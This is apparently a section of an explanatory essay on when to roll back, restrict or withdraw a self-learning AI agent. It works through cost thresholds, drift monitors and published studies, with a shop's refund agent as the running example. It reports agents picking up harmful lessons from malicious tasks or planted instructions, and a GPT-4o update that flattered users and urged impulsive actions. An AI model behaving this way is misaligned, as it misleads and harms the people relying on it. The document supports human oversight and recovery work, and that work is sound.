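Withdrawing the agent is never better than a rollback that removes all the harm, because withdrawal is more disruptive and has no added benefit. Withdrawal may be justified when a rollback would not work, for example because the fault lies in the model or every saved memory contains the bad lesson. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this principle in its recovery method, which restores an earlier version only if that version passes the current checks and pauses the agent if none does.

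The shop can also remove only the agent's refund function and let it keep answering questions about deliveries. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a security system for agents, restricts tools in steps. The first step disables destructive tools, the next two disable network access and code execution, and the last leaves the agent able only to read. After five consecutive safe actions, the system reverses one step. Five is too few when the concern is a change in values, because an agent that breaks the policy in 10% of cases would still follow it five times in a row 59% of the time.

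### Published thresholds

No one appears to have published a numerical threshold for rolling back the whole memory of a deployed agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. That count includes mechanisms for repairing a half-finished task or undoing an outside effect such as a payment, as well as for reverting a stored fact. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists rolling back compromised memory without destroying useful learning as an open question.

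Narayanan and Nagaraj give thresholds for two related decisions, reviewing an agent and taking it out of service. They use the distance between text embeddings to measure how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from a validated baseline. They set the threshold so that 1% to 10% of checks on an unchanged agent exceed it, depending on the agent's risk tier. A person reviews any agent above the threshold. The system takes the agent out of service, along with every agent that depends on it, if the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the review is still open after 2 to 14 days.

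The evidence for the factor of 1.5 is weak. In a simulation of 17 agents with artificial embeddings, the healthy agents scored 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold and the drifted ones 3.3 to 8.3 times. No agent scored between those ranges, so a factor of 1.1 or 3 would have given the same result.

Mao and colleagues' system stops the agent from using a single saved skill after two harmful uses or a risk score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In later harmless tasks, the rate of harmful outcomes was 5.3% without this rule and 4.0% with it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60.7% to 40.7%. Over 150 tasks, that is 30 fewer completed tasks and two fewer harmful outcomes, and a difference of two could easily be chance. If both differences are real, the rule is worthwhile only when a harmful outcome is more than 15 times as bad as an unfinished task.

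Other systems set their thresholds without considering the consequences of mistakes. Pan and colleagues set the score at which their detector flags a memory by maximising F1, a measure that balances missed memories against false flags regardless of how much harm each does. *MemSkill* (2026) returns to its best earlier set of skills whenever a new set scores lower during training, and it states no margin for chance. This rule would not work for a deployed agent, because if an unchanged agent took the same noisy test ten times, its last score would fall below its earlier best about 90% of the time.

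The nearest precedent for a threshold based on costs comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ask when an agent should use a stored answer instead of working the answer out again. Suppose fresh reasoning takes m steps and is right with probability a, a stored answer takes one step, and an error costs as much as L steps. The stored answer is worth using if its reliability r satisfies

r > a − (m − 1) ÷ L

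With m = 5, a = 0.9 and L = 20, a stored answer needs to be right more than 70% of the time, or more than 86% if an error wastes 100 steps. The same logic applies to a whole memory, but harm and lost learning are much harder to quantify than reasoning steps. An operator has to supply its own figures, because a threshold copied from another company would reflect that company's losses.

### One severe event or a rising rate

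An agent that makes 250 refund decisions a day and normally breaks the policy in 2% of them pays about five forbidden refunds a day even when nothing has changed, so one more is almost no evidence of drift. For errors that a healthy agent also makes, the decision to roll back should depend only on the error rate.

The shop should act on a single event if a healthy agent would almost never cause it and the shop cannot reverse it. For example, if the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop should not wait for a second leak to calculate a rate. The cost rule supports this. If the shop prices a leak at $20,000 and fears that the agent now causes one every ten days, h is $2,000 a day, and the threshold for a $1,600 rollback falls to 0.08.

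The leak still does not show that memory was the cause. The agent may have had the fault since release, in which case an earlier memory would be no safer. The shop should therefore first stop the agent from sending customer details, which works whatever the cause. It can then replay the case on copies of the agent. If the agent leaks the address in 12 of 20 replays with its current memory and in none of 20 with last week's, the shop has good grounds to roll back the memory within the hour.

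SAFEHARNESS makes a similar distinction. When its checks confirm that an attacker has planted instructions, it immediately restores the last checkpoint, including the agent's memory. When more than 30% of the last 20 actions break a rule, it only checks later actions more strictly. In one set-up with simulated attacks, it reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% of completed tasks. Lin and colleagues compared entire systems in that test, so the result does not show how much the rollbacks contributed. An attack is also easier to confirm than a gradual change in values, which may never produce one decisive event.

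The shop should write its list of severe events before release, because after an incident, people who want to keep the agent running will find reasons to call the event minor. The list should also be short. If it included every rude reply, the shop would again be reacting to single errors that healthy agents make.

### Acting early or late

The best argument for acting early is that a mistaken rollback is largely reversible. The shop can save the current memory before it restores the old one, and put it back if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose this reduces the cost of a mistaken rollback to $600, while a justified one still costs $1,600. The shop should then roll back when

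p × (4,000 − 1,600) > (1 − p) × 600, that is, when p > 0.2

Keeping the newer memory therefore halves the threshold. Harm can also increase quickly. In two of Mao and colleagues' set-ups, harm in later tasks rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the agents learned from three malicious tasks, and six more malicious tasks raised it only to 41.3%. An operator who waits for more evidence in such a case lets most of the damage happen first, and a rollback cannot undo all of it.

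Those who would act later point out that losing what the agent has learned matters more than the work of copying files. If a regular customer has asked for replacements instead of refunds, a rollback discards that preference along with the bad lesson, and customers notice when an agent forgets what they told it. The 30 unfinished tasks in Mao and colleagues' experiment suggest that the lost learning can be large compared with the harm prevented. A second version of their system kept more of what it had learned. It first made a doubtful skill less likely to come up, then quarantined it, and removed it only on stronger evidence. It also checked that its edits to skills preserved useful steps. With both measures, task completion was 52.0%, close to the 53.3% without any protection, while harm fell from 21.3% to 5.3%.

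People also learn to ignore alarms when many of them are false. If employees come to dismiss half of all alarms, the shop loses the full $4,000 on half of the real changes, an average of $2,000 per change. With a less sensitive detector that takes three days longer but that everyone trusts, it would lose only $1,200. This favours a high threshold for anything that interrupts people's work. The shop can still stop memory writes at the first sign of trouble, since few customers would notice.

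Each side is right about some responses. The shop should act early when a response is easy to reverse and ask for more evidence when it would discard what the agent has learned. A rollback needs less evidence if the shop has a tested way to restore the newer memory.

### Automatic and human decisions

A program can respond to an alarm at three in the morning, while an employee may not see it until eleven. If the agent can do at most $400 of harm a day, those eight hours cost at most $133, much less than an unnecessary rollback, so the shop can wait for a person to decide. If the agent could do $40,000 of harm a day, the same delay could cost over $13,000, and the program should act without waiting.

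A person can also consider facts that a threshold doesn't include, such as a change in the refund policy that morning. Automatic rollback also gives attackers something to exploit, and Ding and colleagues list rollback itself as a new target. A fraudster who learned which complaints set off the alarm could trigger a rollback that erased everything the shop's agent had learned about fraud.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a recovery program that returns a task to the point before the drift began. If the agent has since made a change that is irreversible or unrelated to the task, the program calls a person instead. This division makes sense for the shop too. A program could undo a lesson that no customer has yet encountered, but a person should decide what to do about refunds the agent has already promised.

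Human review fails if nobody does it, so Narayanan and Nagaraj set a deadline after which their system acts automatically. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for approving changes that agents make to themselves. It recommends that operators decide before a trial begins what condition would stop it and who has authority to stop it. The risk of the change should determine who may order a rollback, and operators should assign the risk level before they see any results. Lonkar also treats rollback as a procedure that operators test in advance, which matters for the cost rule because an operator who has never restored a memory does not know c.

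### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the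 model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Like the ladder, this response started with a quick partial remedy and moved to a slower, complete one. OpenAI also had good reason to act quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even slight harm to each would have added up, and going back meant losing only a few days of a new version.

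The choice before release was harder. The testers' remarks were vague, some were more about tone and style, and a company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very few. But the remarks only had to justify a retest, which needs much weaker evidence than cancelling the update. A short delay to write and run a test for sycophancy would have done little harm compared with a public withdrawal.

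The favourable numbers were also weak evidence. The comparison test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings. A model that had learned to please its raters would do well on such a test whether or not it had become more helpful. Testing with more users would not have removed this bias. Lonkar simulated a scoring system that overrated new versions of an agent by 0.25, when the harmful versions were actually worse by 0.10. Without a correction for the bias, the approval procedure accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, whether each test had 5,000 cases or 80,000. After Lonkar compared the scores with a trusted reference on separate cases and corrected for the difference, the procedure accepted no harmful versions.

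In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as formal grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the comparison tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It gave no numerical threshold for blocking or withdrawing a model.

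OpenAI restored an earlier model, which would not have changed the contents of users' saved memories. The company noted that those memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The shop's agent learns from star ratings much as GPT-4o learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so high ratings should never cancel an alarm about refunds.
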